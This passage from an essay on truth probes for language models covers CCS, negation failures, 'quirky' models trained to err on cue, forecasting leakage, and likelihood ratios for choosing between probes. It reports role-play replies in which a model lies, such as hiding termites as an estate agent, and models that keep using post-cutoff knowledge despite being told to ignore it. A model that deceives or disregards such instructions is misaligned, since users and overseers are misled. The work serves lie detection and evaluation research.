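A member of the team behind CCS replied that this suggested there was "just functionally one truth-like feature", and that the 20 directions might all sort statements in roughly the same way. In a simple example from the discussion, every true statement has the activations (1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first activation classifies every statement correctly, and so does a probe that uses only the second, even though their directions are at right angles. Removing the diagonal direction, which runs through both points, moves every statement to (0, 0), so neither probe can then distinguish true statements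 from false ones.

The reply is right that directions at right angles needn't be different candidates, but the removal experiment can't show that there is only one candidate. Suppose that in the same example the first activation follows the model's information and the second follows popular opinion. The two activations agree on all the known facts, so those facts still lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and removing the diagonal still makes both probes useless on them. The statement that Halmouth is larger than Dunwell might lie at (−1, 1). That point has no component along the diagonal, so the removal doesn't move it, and the two probes still give it opposite labels.

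Counting the candidates therefore requires comparing the labels that the 20 probes give, preferably on statements unlike those used to fit them. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often two probes disagree. If one is right 92 per cent of the time and another 91 per cent, they could disagree about as few as 1 per cent of the statements or as many as 17 per cent. The reply also raises the question of whether the directions make meaningfully different predictions, which seems the right question.

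Two of Roger's other results matter for judging a probe. On some easy collections, probes with random weights were right about 75 per cent of the time on average, once he had chosen the better of the two ways to assign "true" and "false". A CCS probe with 80 per cent accuracy there would be much less impressive than it sounds. On new questions, CCS probes also sometimes had a higher loss than the 0.20 obtained by always answering 0.4, and they often treated both answers to a question as true, or both as false. The method relies on consistency to find truth, but the probes' consistency was partly the result of overfitting to the questions they were fitted on.

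### What the word "not" reveals

Negated statements have separated real probes more clearly than any count of directions. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 that an earlier probe, fitted to plain statements such as "Galileo Galilei lived in Italy", failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. In LLaMA3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, they found two directions that both separate true plain statements from false ones. They approximated the activations for each statement as

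activations ≈ topic average + τ × G + τ × p × P

Here G and P are the two directions, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one.

| Statement | Truth | Along G | Along P |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Bhopal is in India | true | + | + |
| Indium has the symbol As | false | − | − |
| The Spanish word "dos" does not mean "enemy" | true | + | − |
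| The city of Paris is not in France | false | − | + |

Direction G tracks truth in every row, while direction P tracks whether the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. Direction P may reflect little more than whether two names are associated, as Paris and France are.

When a probe is fitted only to plain statements, G and P fit the data equally well, and the resulting probe is a mixture of both. On negated statements, G and P shift the probe's output in opposite directions. If they are equally strong, they cancel and the probe does no better than chance. If P is stronger, the probe misclassifies most of the statements.

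Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the relative contributions of the two directions depend on the layer. They tested four models with roughly two to nine billion parameters, and concentrated on one closely related to Bürger's model. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation connected with truth and G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent. In later layers, G accounted for the larger share.

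The measure of performance was *AUROC*, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every false statement above every true one gives 0. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted to plain statements about cities scored almost 1 on new statements of the same kind. The probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated statements, while those from the middle layers did well.

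Suppose a researcher has one such probe from layer 7 and another from layer 20. Both classify plain statements about cities almost perfectly, including ones she held back from fitting, so she can't choose between them on that basis. Testing them on negated statements about the same cities helps, even if the probes were fitted using the same facts, as when "Paris is in France" was used for fitting and "Paris is not in France" is used for testing.

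Bürger and colleagues used their finding to build a better probe. They fitted G using both plain and negated statements, fitted a second direction that detects only whether a statement is negated, and then classified statements by their scores on those two directions alone. They compared this probe with three others on topics left out of the fitting. They also tested all four on 104 replies in which the model had either clearly lied or clearly told the truth while playing a role. In one role, the model was an estate agent with a reason to hide termites from a buyer.

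| Probe | Topics left out of the fitting | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' probe | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression (a standard way of fitting weights to labels) | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference between the true and false averages | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

Anyone who chose a probe by its accuracy on new topics would have picked logistic regression by a narrow margin, even though it was much worse at detecting lies. The exact gap is uncertain, because the replies came from only 26 scenarios and the accuracy of logistic regression varied by about eight percentage points between fittings.

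### Probes in contexts where the model answers wrongly

A probe might also track whatever the model is about to output, which is hard to distinguish from tracking the truth if the model usually answers correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately built models whose outputs sometimes differ from the truth. They trained each model further to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 such models from eight language models and twelve collections of questions.

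The team fitted probes only to prompts containing Alice. The model's answer matched the correct answer in all of these, so the labels couldn't show which of the two a probe had learned. They then applied the probes to prompts containing Bob.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues measured this by comparing the probes' AUROC with two limits. The lower limit was the AUROC of probes fitted to Bob's mistakes, and the upper limit was the AUROC of probes fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts. Their best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, covered 89 per cent of the distance between the limits. In a harder test, they fitted the probes only to Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. The best method then had an AUROC of 0.79, about 75 per cent of the way from the lower limit of 0.53 to the upper limit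 of 0.87.

In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as it did at the best layer. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, so one can use it to favour one candidate before anybody has settled a disputed statement. Keynes would have recognised this as a reason for preferring a hypothesis, separate from its fit with the facts.

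CCS did worse than the best method here, covering 54 per cent of the distance in the harder test. Since it needs no labels, the researchers could also fit it to all the prompts, including Bob's hard ones. This should have been a great advantage, but CCS then covered only 15 per cent. It may have picked up the difference between Alice's and Bob's prompts instead of truth, as it did with "Banana" and "Shed" in the other experiment. Hitchcock and Sober advise using all the data once there is a good safeguard against overfitting, but their advice assumes that the method is fitted to the right target.

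CCS probes that did better on Alice's easy questions generally also did better on Bob's hard ones. Probes fitted to labels were less predictable, and some that did equally well on Alice's questions differed greatly on Bob's. Performance on the known facts was therefore a better guide to how a CCS probe would do elsewhere, although CCS probes performed less well to begin with.

These results are encouraging for researchers who want probe A, but Bob's mistakes are probably easier to avoid than popular errors. The models had learned their facts from an enormous amount of text before the researchers taught them Bob's mistakes, whereas popular opinion appears throughout that text. The researchers taught the mistakes mostly by changing a small number of additional weights. When they retrained all the weights instead, the average share of the distance that the probing methods covered in the harder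 test fell slightly, from 56 to 53 per cent.

### Harder statements and different wording

More recently, Poulis and colleagues found further limits by giving models statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe fitted to similar statements about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on those about five, where guessing would give 0.5. A probe fitted to five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was available. The two-city probe's improvement over guessing was only about a fifth as large.

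This failure differs from the one with negated statements. A score near 0 shows that the probe is tracking a property other than truth that gives the opposite answers. A score near 0.5 shows that it has mostly stopped tracking anything relevant. This second failure is a risk with the census statement, because a model would have to combine records of births and housing to work out which town is larger. Even if probe A tracks the model's information about simple facts, its label for Halmouth might be close to random, and its success when the census came out might be luck.

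The wording of the prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues asked "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions they found for simple facts about cities were almost at right angles to those they found without the question. Probes with such different directions can still agree, as the discussion of Roger's directions showed. But the probes fitted without the question also performed much worse at some layers when it was added.

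Some probes do transfer well. A probe fitted to simple sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. The sums and the cities seem to have little in common except something close to truth. Other recent studies, as Poulis and colleagues summarise them, are similarly mixed. Junteng Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes transfer better when fitted to more than 40 varied collections. Patrick Haller and colleagues found in 2025 that probes are fragile when the statements are altered. In 2026 Zhuofan Ying and colleagues proposed that models have a spectrum of truth directions, from very general ones to ones that work only for a particular kind of truth, such as truth within a fiction.

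A more basic doubt is whether a probe needs the language model at all. The words of a statement may give away its label. If the true statements in a collection tend to mention famous towns, for example, a classifier that sees only the text could do well without any information about geography. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Then

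share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a classifier that sees only the wording labels 80 per cent of the statements correctly, the ceiling is 95 per cent, and a probe gets 89 per cent. Only accuracy above 80 per cent can show that the model contributes anything, and the probe has recovered 9 of those 15 points, or 60 per cent. If the wording alone gave 88 per cent, the same probe would have recovered only 1 of 7 points.

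Garg applied the method to four influential probing studies, which claimed that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth, and facts about their users. Some of the claims held up when compared with a baseline computed from the text alone, but the text largely accounted for others.

A probe can score lower on new material because the ceiling is lower. In one of Garg's tests on a small model, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information. The share recovered rose slightly, from 78 to 82 per cent, so the lower score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the quantity. A lower ceiling doesn't explain the result on the five-city statements, because the probe fitted to those statements scored much higher.

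Comparing a probe with the wording rules out rivals that rely only on the wording, but it can't distinguish probe A from probe B. Both use information that the model has added to the words, so both could score far above the floor.

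## What counts as a new fact for a truth probe

A fair test of two probes needs facts that are new to them, but it isn't obvious what counts as new. Machine-learning researchers call every output of a model a "prediction", including its answers to examples from its own training data. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) conclude that most correct outputs are largely accommodations rather than predictions in the philosophers' sense.

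The definitions of prediction and accommodation are adapted from Roger White's. Training selects one setting of a model's weights from all possible settings, much as White's theorist selects one theory from many. A correct output for some input is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction if it didn't.

By these definitions, a correct answer about an example the model never saw looks like a prediction, but Pizzochero and Ratti disagree and use a small experiment to explain why. They trained an image classifier to detect metastases (cancer that has spread) in small patches of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. Its AUROC was 0.98 on patches from slides they had held back, and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

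In their view, training selects a model for the patterns in its examples, not for each example separately. A held-back patch from the first hospital has the same staining and the same signs of cancer as the training patches, so they count a correct answer about it as pure accommodation. A patch from the second hospital shares the signs of cancer but not the staining, so a correct answer about it is partly accommodation and partly prediction.

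They measure the mixture with a *prediction score*. Just before it answers, the classifier turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers. Pizzochero and Ratti rescale every list to the same length, find the k training patches with the most similar lists, and calculate

S = (average distance to the k nearest training patches) / √2

A score of 0 means the patch coincides with training patches, and 1 means it is as far from them as possible. With k set to 10, the median score for answers about the second hospital was 0.11 when the answer was correct and 0.19 when it was wrong.

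They found the same with ESM-2, a much larger model that fills in missing letters in protein sequences and was trained on data from 2021 or earlier. They hid 15 per cent of the letters in 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026. The median score of the model's correct guesses was 0.17, so most of them were close to something in the training data, even though the inputs were five years newer.

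### Are most correct outputs accommodations?

The definitions are about a particular input. If its patterns are substituted for it, as in the argument, almost any success counts as an accommodation. Even Mendeleev's famous prediction of gallium's atomic weight would be mostly accommodation, because he estimated the weight from gallium's neighbours in the table, using a pattern he had found in the known elements.

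Pizzochero and Ratti answer a similar objection about general relativity. They reply that Einstein also relied on principles that didn't come from the data, whereas a machine-learning model gets nearly everything from its training examples. This may explain why the bending of starlight counts as a new fact, but it doesn't obviously explain why gallium does, since the periodic law itself came from the data.

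Their standard also does not distinguish held-back patches from training patches, although only success on held-back patches is evidence against overfitting. Use-novelty preserves this distinction, but pure accommodation in their sense does not.

The prediction score has its own problem, because the classifier's answer is a weighted sum of the same 512 numbers. A patch it classifies confidently will therefore tend to lie near training patches with that label, however different it looks. The score also barely differs between the two hospitals. Depending on k, the median for correct answers ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 on held-back patches from the first hospital and from 0.10 to 0.19 on patches from the second. Pizzochero and Ratti interpret this as showing that the answers for the second hospital are accommodation-like too. It could equally mean that the classifier has learned to ignore staining,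 which a hospital would want.

They are right, though, that success on the first hospital's patches can't show whether the classifier relies on cancer or on staining. Testing it on the second hospital's patches separates the two, and Pizzochero and Ratti themselves say that correct answers under such a change are what should raise confidence in a model. The same problem arises in testing probes A and B when every test statement comes from a collection in which truth and popular opinion agree. A probe can still make a prediction about a held-out statement, but it matters what else that statement has in common with the facts used to build the probe.

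### Three ways to use a fact

The metastasis classifier started from random weights, so its training patches were its only source of information. A truth probe, by contrast, reads a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. A fact may have been among the labels used to fit the probe or in the text used to train the language model. The researcher may also have known it when she chose a layer, a prompt and a set of statements.

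Take the statement "The last census counted more people in Halmouth than in Dunwell", which is true and was public long before anyone trained the model. The researcher leaves it out of the labelled statements, so it doesn't affect the probe's weights and is *new to the fitting*.

The result isn't *new to the model*, because the training text reported it and people who had read it then said that Halmouth was larger. In the toy example, the same text therefore raised both activations, so both probes label the statement true and their success doesn't help us choose between them.

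The statement is also not *new to the researcher*. She may have chosen a layer because probes there did well on similar statements, dropped a prompt that gave odd answers about towns she knew, and left out towns whose figures are disputed. She never gave the fitting program a label for this statement, but her knowledge of such facts helped to shape the probe.

An ordinary held-out fact is new only in the sense that the probe wasn't fitted on it, which is enough for some purposes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models store facts that they don't reveal in their answers. They fitted probes on about 2,000 questions, such as who wrote a book or who married a person, and tested them on about 1,700 others. Facts that the model had never read would have been useless for this purpose.

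Across three models, the probes ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any method based on the models' output probabilities, by 40 per cent on average. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This is good evidence that probes can find information that is missing from the model's outputs. But the model presumably learned who wrote a book from text that named the author, so probes A and B could both have found the right answers.

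It is easier to overlook how a researcher's choices can let test labels influence a probe. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study that fitted probes to five topics and tested them on a sixth. For the model OPT-6.7b, the best of the five layers they compared was the 20th, where the probes were right 71 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent at the last layer. On sentences the model had written itself, accuracy was 60 per cent at the 20th layer and 64 per cent at the last. A researcher who chose the layer by its results on held-out topics would have used those topics' labels to select a probe, even though the probe was not fitted to them, and would have picked a layer that was less accurate than the last on the model's own sentences.

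Servedio and colleagues also built a set of statements that leaves out facts the model seems not to have learned. They keep a true statement only if the model assigns it a high probability relative to the alternatives. This makes sense for testing whether a model recognises what it has learned. However, the true statements that score highest on this measure are probably also the ones people repeat most often, so the filter may remove the statements on which probes A and B would disagree.

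Some old facts can separate the two probes. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) contrasts claims that are as true or false as they sound, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", with common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The researchers put claims of the first kind in the prompt as examples, then asked about the second kind. During training, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true, instead of steadily improving.

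This experiment tested models' answers rather than probes, but the same claims would make a good test for a probe. Their one weakness is that most people who write about the length of Mercury's day know the surprising answer, so a probe that follows what people write may also get it right.

### What the date guarantees

By contrast, the result of next year's census can't be among the labels or in the training text, and if the researcher has already frozen her probes, it can't have influenced her choices either.

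| Fact | A label in the fitting? | In the training text? | Known to the researcher when she chose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last census, among the labelled statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last census, held out | No | Yes | Yes |
| A held-out event after the training cutoff, with the probes not yet frozen | No | No | Yes |
| Next year's census, with the probes frozen | No | No | No |

As with scientific theories, the date matters only because it guarantees that nobody used the fact. For a probe, the result has to come after the training cutoff, the fitting of the probes and the researcher's last choice. The last condition is easy to break. If probe A gets the census wrong and the researcher then moves to a layer where the probe would have been right, the census is no longer new to her.

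The guarantee doesn't make a fact useful. Next year's census will also count more people in London than in Leeds, and both probes will classify that statement as true. Some statements about new events can be judged without new information. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a check on 800 false claims about events after a model's cutoff, in which the model had to name its basis for judging each one. One possible basis was general knowledge, for example that the World Economic Forum doesn't implant microchips. A model can reject that claim without any information about the Forum's latest meeting, and so can either probe.

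Truth probes may also do worse on new statements for reasons unrelated to truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that probes worked well on the original statements in four collections, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.98, but got worse as superficial changes made the statements less like the model's training text. A statement about next year will often contain names and phrases that are absent from that text.

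The activations may even carry a trace of when the model learned about something. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers gave a model further training in six stages. A linear probe could then distinguish things the model had learned about in the first stage from those in the last, with over 90 per cent accuracy. If a truth probe were trained on a labelled collection whose false statements concerned more recent things, it might partly follow recency and would then be likely to make mistakes about new events.

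### When the wording reveals the outcome

Forecasting researchers have found that the guarantee fails easily. They often test language models by *backtesting*, which means asking about past events as if they were still to come. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a test in 2025 includes the question because its answer is already known, the answer must be no.

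They found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one collection had resolved early in this way, so answering them needed no forecasting. In another collection, at least 10 per cent were trivial for the same reason.

Questions written afterwards from news reports can be worse, because newspapers seldom report things that didn't happen. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) takes its questions from daily news, and Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer its yes-or-no questions with over 80 per cent accuracy. One question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, is whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit.

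The same could happen with Halmouth. If someone collects test statements from headlines after the census, "Dunwell has overtaken Halmouth" will be among them because it surprised people. True statements collected this way would tend to be surprising and oddly specific, and a probe could do well by detecting those traits. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) instructs the model that writes the questions to leave out anything that suggests a later date. That removes obvious hints but not the effect of what newspapers choose to report. It is safer to write each statement and its opposite before the outcome.

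### Uncertain cutoffs and leaked text

A company's stated cutoff is also a weak guarantee that a model wasn't trained on later events. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. Asked for the date in 2023 when President Biden met President Xi, it answered that there was no record of a meeting. When the prompt first stated that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November. They add that in October newspapers were already discussing a possible visit, so the answer may have been a guess.

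Either way, asking a model what it knows is not a reliable check. The researchers behind the misinformation study did this for 20 events and treated eight as later than the cutoff, including the Paris Olympics of 2024. The model's answers are some evidence, but GPT-4o also denied knowing about the meeting. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as the limit, since nobody can train a finished model on later text. (A company can still add later facts to the standing instructions that it gives a model, but a researcher who runs the model herself can leave those out.)

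Another idea is to tell the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models 477 forecasting questions, some with outcomes from before all the models' training cutoffs and some from after. They told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. The models still did much better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap. The models' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned later events. So adding "It is now 2022" to the prompt doesn't make an old fact new to the model, and a model may use later knowledge even when its reasoning doesn't mention it.

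The newer questions might have been harder, which would explain part of that gap. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. They used the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff was around the end of the year, scored 0.136, although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither could have read about.

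This is good evidence that DeepSeek's later training text helped, but not that it helped by revealing outcomes. DeepSeek had also read three more months of background news. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show how misleading this can be. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have leaked. Four of the five still did noticeably better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, as if they had seen the answers. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and this knowledge goes stale. (The effect isn't universal. *FOReCAst* (2025) found no clear advantage for questions close to the cutoff.)

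Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leaked outcomes from this legitimate kind of knowledge, however many questions there are. They also show that a small leak can do a lot of damage. Suppose a leak moves a forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the share of the distance from the honest forecast to the outcome that the leak covers. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the Brier score is (1 − w)² times the honest score. If an honest forecaster gives 40 per cent to something that then happens, her Brier score is 0.36. A leak that covers half the distance moves her forecast to 70 per cent and lowers her score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the way to the score of 0 she would get by knowing the answer.

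Their remedy is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get later, but memorised outcomes stop at once. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious when scores before and after the cutoff were simply compared. The same test would work for a truth probe scored on statements about each month before and after the cutoff.

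If a few reports of the new census leaked into the training text, probe A might label Dunwell as larger because the model was trained on the result, while probe B might still follow the older and more common opinion. The fact would still separate the probes, but it would exaggerate how well probe A does on facts that no text has reported. Many reports might also change the popular opinion in the text, and then the probes would agree.

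*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes looking for leaks by splitting a model's written reasoning into separate claims and finding out when each became known. This method doesn't work for a probe, because a probe gives a score without any written reasoning.

### Probes tested on recent events

No published experiment seems to have fitted truth probes to known facts, frozen them, and then scored them on events after the model's training cutoff. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) came closest in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They fitted probes to the activations of an eight-billion-parameter forecasting model as it worked on questions about the news, and used the probes to predict whether the model's forecasts would turn out to be right.

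On 3,020 forecasts held out for testing, the chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.756, about the same as the 0.758 for the confidence that the model stated in words. The probe was better *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the forecasts were right. Its average error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93 per cent were right only 70 per cent of the time. With a second model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was also better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691.

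These results suggest that activations contain usable information about recent events, but they don't help much in choosing between probes A and B. Sarfati and colleagues fitted their probes to the success of earlier forecasts, not to the truth of known statements. They also didn't compare probes that agreed about the past but disagreed about the future. They could look up every outcome while choosing layers and probe types, so only the separation of their data kept that knowledge from influencing the test.

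The questions also show how hard it is to be sure a fact is new. Most prompts included news articles. When the articles mentioned the right answer, the model gave it 86 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 33 per cent otherwise. One sample question, given without articles, asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first hearing in June 2025. The answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court, where such cases in England normally begin. The hearing was a new event, but anyone who knew the usual procedure could have named the court years earlier.

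Someone could run the missing experiment today with an older model whose weights are public, using events from the several years since its release, which are new to the model. To keep those events from influencing the choice of probes, the researchers could fix the layer, prompt and threshold by a rule that uses only facts from before the cutoff, and have someone who hasn't seen the probes' labels write the test statements. But the older the model, the less information its training text contains about recent events. For many of the test statements, that information wouldn't support any answer, so a correct label from probe A would be luck.

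## How much new facts should shift the choice between probes

Suppose the researchers freeze probes A and B before the census and then wait for new facts. They want to compare the hypothesis that A is the probe that tracks the truth with the hypothesis that B is. For each fact, they need the likelihood ratio between the hypotheses.

Most new facts won't shift the researchers' choice between probes A and B at all. For example, both probes label it true that the census will count more people in London than in Leeds. If a truth-tracking probe is right about such easy statements 98 per cent of the time, this one has a 0.98 chance of coming true whether A or B is the probe that tracks truth. The ratio of those chances is 1, and multiplying a thousand such ratios together still gives 1. These facts do count against the possibility that neither probe tracks anything.

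On a disputed statement, exactly one of the probes is right. Suppose that probe A is right with probability 0.7 if it is the truth-tracking probe, and with probability 0.3 if probe B is. (Even a truth-tracking probe makes mistakes, because the model's information is incomplete.) Each success for A then multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each failure divides them by 7/3. If A is right about 8 of 10 disputed statements,

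ratio = (7/3)⁸ × (3/7)² = (7/3)⁶ ≈ 161

Researchers who started with even odds should now be over 99 per cent sure of A. If they had thought B was 20 times as probable as A, perhaps because popular opinion is so prominent in the training text, they should now be about 89 per cent sure of A.

The figure of 161 depends heavily on the 0.7, which nobody knows.

| Chance that the truth-tracking probe is right about a disputed statement | Ratio after A gets 8 of 10 |
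|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 161 |
| 0.9 | 531,441 |

If the researchers know only that the chance is above one half, and consider every value from 0.5 to 1 equally probable, averaging over those values gives a ratio of about 30. This ratio is still large, and it better reflects what they know.

A more serious problem is that both probes might be guessing. The model may have read too little about recent events to support any answer to the disputed statements. Comparing a truth-tracking probe A with a probe that guesses gives

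0.7⁸ × 0.3² / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 5.3

The ten facts favour probe A over probe B by 161 to 1, but they favour A over guesswork by only about 5 to 1. If the researchers considered all three possibilities equally probable at the start, they should now give A a probability of 84 per cent, guesswork 16 per cent and B about half of one per cent. They therefore need many more facts to rely on A with confidence than to discard B.

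More facts would help with this. In the comparison between A and B, only the size of A's lead matters, so 53 successes out of 100 would also give a ratio of 161. But that ratio would be badly misleading on its own. A probe that is right 70 per cent of the time should get about 70 successes, and 53 is about 480 times as probable under guesswork as under the truth-tracking hypothesis.

### Ten facts that may be worth only five

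Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are *independent*, meaning that if A (or B) is the truth-tracking probe, the result for one statement doesn't change the chances for the next. Ten statements about the same census could easily violate this assumption. If the model's information about births and housing is out of date, probe A may be wrong about several towns for the same reason.

Suppose the ten statements form five pairs, and the two statements in each pair always come out the same way. Then A's 8 successes out of 10 count as only 4 out of 5, and the ratio is (7/3)³, or about 13. If all ten depended on a single question, even ten successes would give a ratio of only 7/3. The researchers would learn more from one statement about a census, one about a court case and one about a harvest than from a long list of towns.

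If the statements are independent, they can also work out how long to wait. A ratio of 161 requires a lead of six. If A tracks the truth, its lead grows by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per disputed statement, so they will need about 15 disputed statements on average. They can check the score after every result and stop as soon as the lead reaches six, because if B is the probe that tracks the truth, the chance that A ever gets that far ahead is (3/7)⁶, or 1 in 161, however long they continue. The researcher with the sleeping students didn't have this protection because she applied the same 5 per cent standard at every look.

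The researchers also need to check only the statements on which the probes disagree. They can run both probes on thousands of statements about the coming year and later look up the outcomes of just the disputed ones.

A larger set of candidates requires more facts. A disputed statement provides at most

1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.12

bits of information, even if it divides the candidates evenly. Burns's estimate of up to three bits would therefore require about 25 statements. Roger's estimate in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, at least 20 bits, would require about 170. One commenter on Burns's plan thought that a model might have so many truth-like directions that hundreds of bits would be necessary. If the number were 300, the researchers would need about 2,500 disputed statements, which is a lot to wait for but not a lot to collect from the past.

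### Old facts, and facts a probe was fitted to

These calculations don't include dates. Suppose the ten disputed statements concern the nineteenth century, and nobody used them to fit the probes or to choose a layer, a prompt or a threshold. If a truth-tracking probe has the same 0.7 probability of being right about each statement, then 8 successes out of 10 again give a ratio of 161. A strong predictivist would want to give extra weight to facts that became known only after the probes were built, but the calculation has no term for this.

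Old facts may even distinguish between the probes faster. If the training text contains the correct answer to a popular misconception, a truth-tracking probe might be right nine times in ten, and each success would multiply the odds by 9 instead of 7/3. But such successes would be weaker evidence about how A will do on facts that no text has reported.

Researchers already have a collection of such facts. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed so that some people would answer wrongly because of false beliefs. They paired the questions with true and false answers and fitted a separate probe to each *attention head* (a part of a layer that carries information from one word to another) in the model LLaMA-7B. The best probe correctly classified 83.3 per cent of the held-out pairs.

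A probe that follows popular errors should do badly on these questions. But Li and colleagues fitted their probes to other pairs from the same collection, so a probe could have learned that popular-sounding answers in it are often wrong. To use the collection to choose between A and B, researchers would have to exclude all of it from the fitting.

Suppose someone adds the ten disputed facts to the labelled statements and refits probe B. The refitted probe gets all ten right, while probe A got eight. This perfect score is no evidence that the refitted probe tracks the truth, because the fitting program would have produced a probe that got all ten right either way. The likelihood ratio for the score is therefore 1. Adding the ten labels may well have improved probe B, but the researchers need further disputed statements to find out.

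### Why a linear probe can fit almost anything

This argument assumes that the fitting program can fit any labels, which is easily met even when the probe is only a weighted sum. GPT-J, one of the models in Roger's experiments, has 4,096 activations at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer has 4,096 weights. If the program may also move the threshold, it has 4,097 numbers to adjust.

Suppose we want the score to be exactly one above the threshold for every statement that someone has labelled true, and exactly one below it for every statement labelled false. Each statement gives one equation:

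w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆ − threshold = +1 or −1

The activations are known, so each equation is linear in the 4,097 unknowns. With up to 4,097 statements, there are no more equations than unknowns, so the equations have a solution whatever the labels are, as long as the statements' points are in *general position*. This means that the points have no exact coincidences, such as three lying on one line.

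White compared theorising to taking a theory off a library shelf, and Pizzochero and Ratti apply this comparison to machine learning. For a researcher with 500 labelled statements, the shelf holds a linear probe that fits each possible set of labels, so some probe would still fit them all if every label were replaced with the result of a coin toss.

With fewer activations, a good fit can mean something. If there are only two, a linear probe can produce any labelling of three statements, but not of four. For example, if the four points are the corners of a square, no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. In general, the number of labellings of n statements that a linear probe on d activations can fit is

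2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. This holds when the points are in general position. For ten statements and two activations it gives 92 labellings out of 1,024, or 9 per cent. If a linear probe on two activations chosen in advance fits all ten labels, the fit is therefore about 11 times as probable if those activations separate true statements from false ones as it is if the labels have nothing to do with them.

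That agrees with the objection to the fourth step of White's argument, which is that accommodation can be evidence when it is hard to achieve. It also explains why prediction matters so much for probes. Fitting a probe to known facts is usually too easy to provide much evidence, so nearly all of the evidence has to come from facts the program didn't have.

### Which of the old arguments carry over

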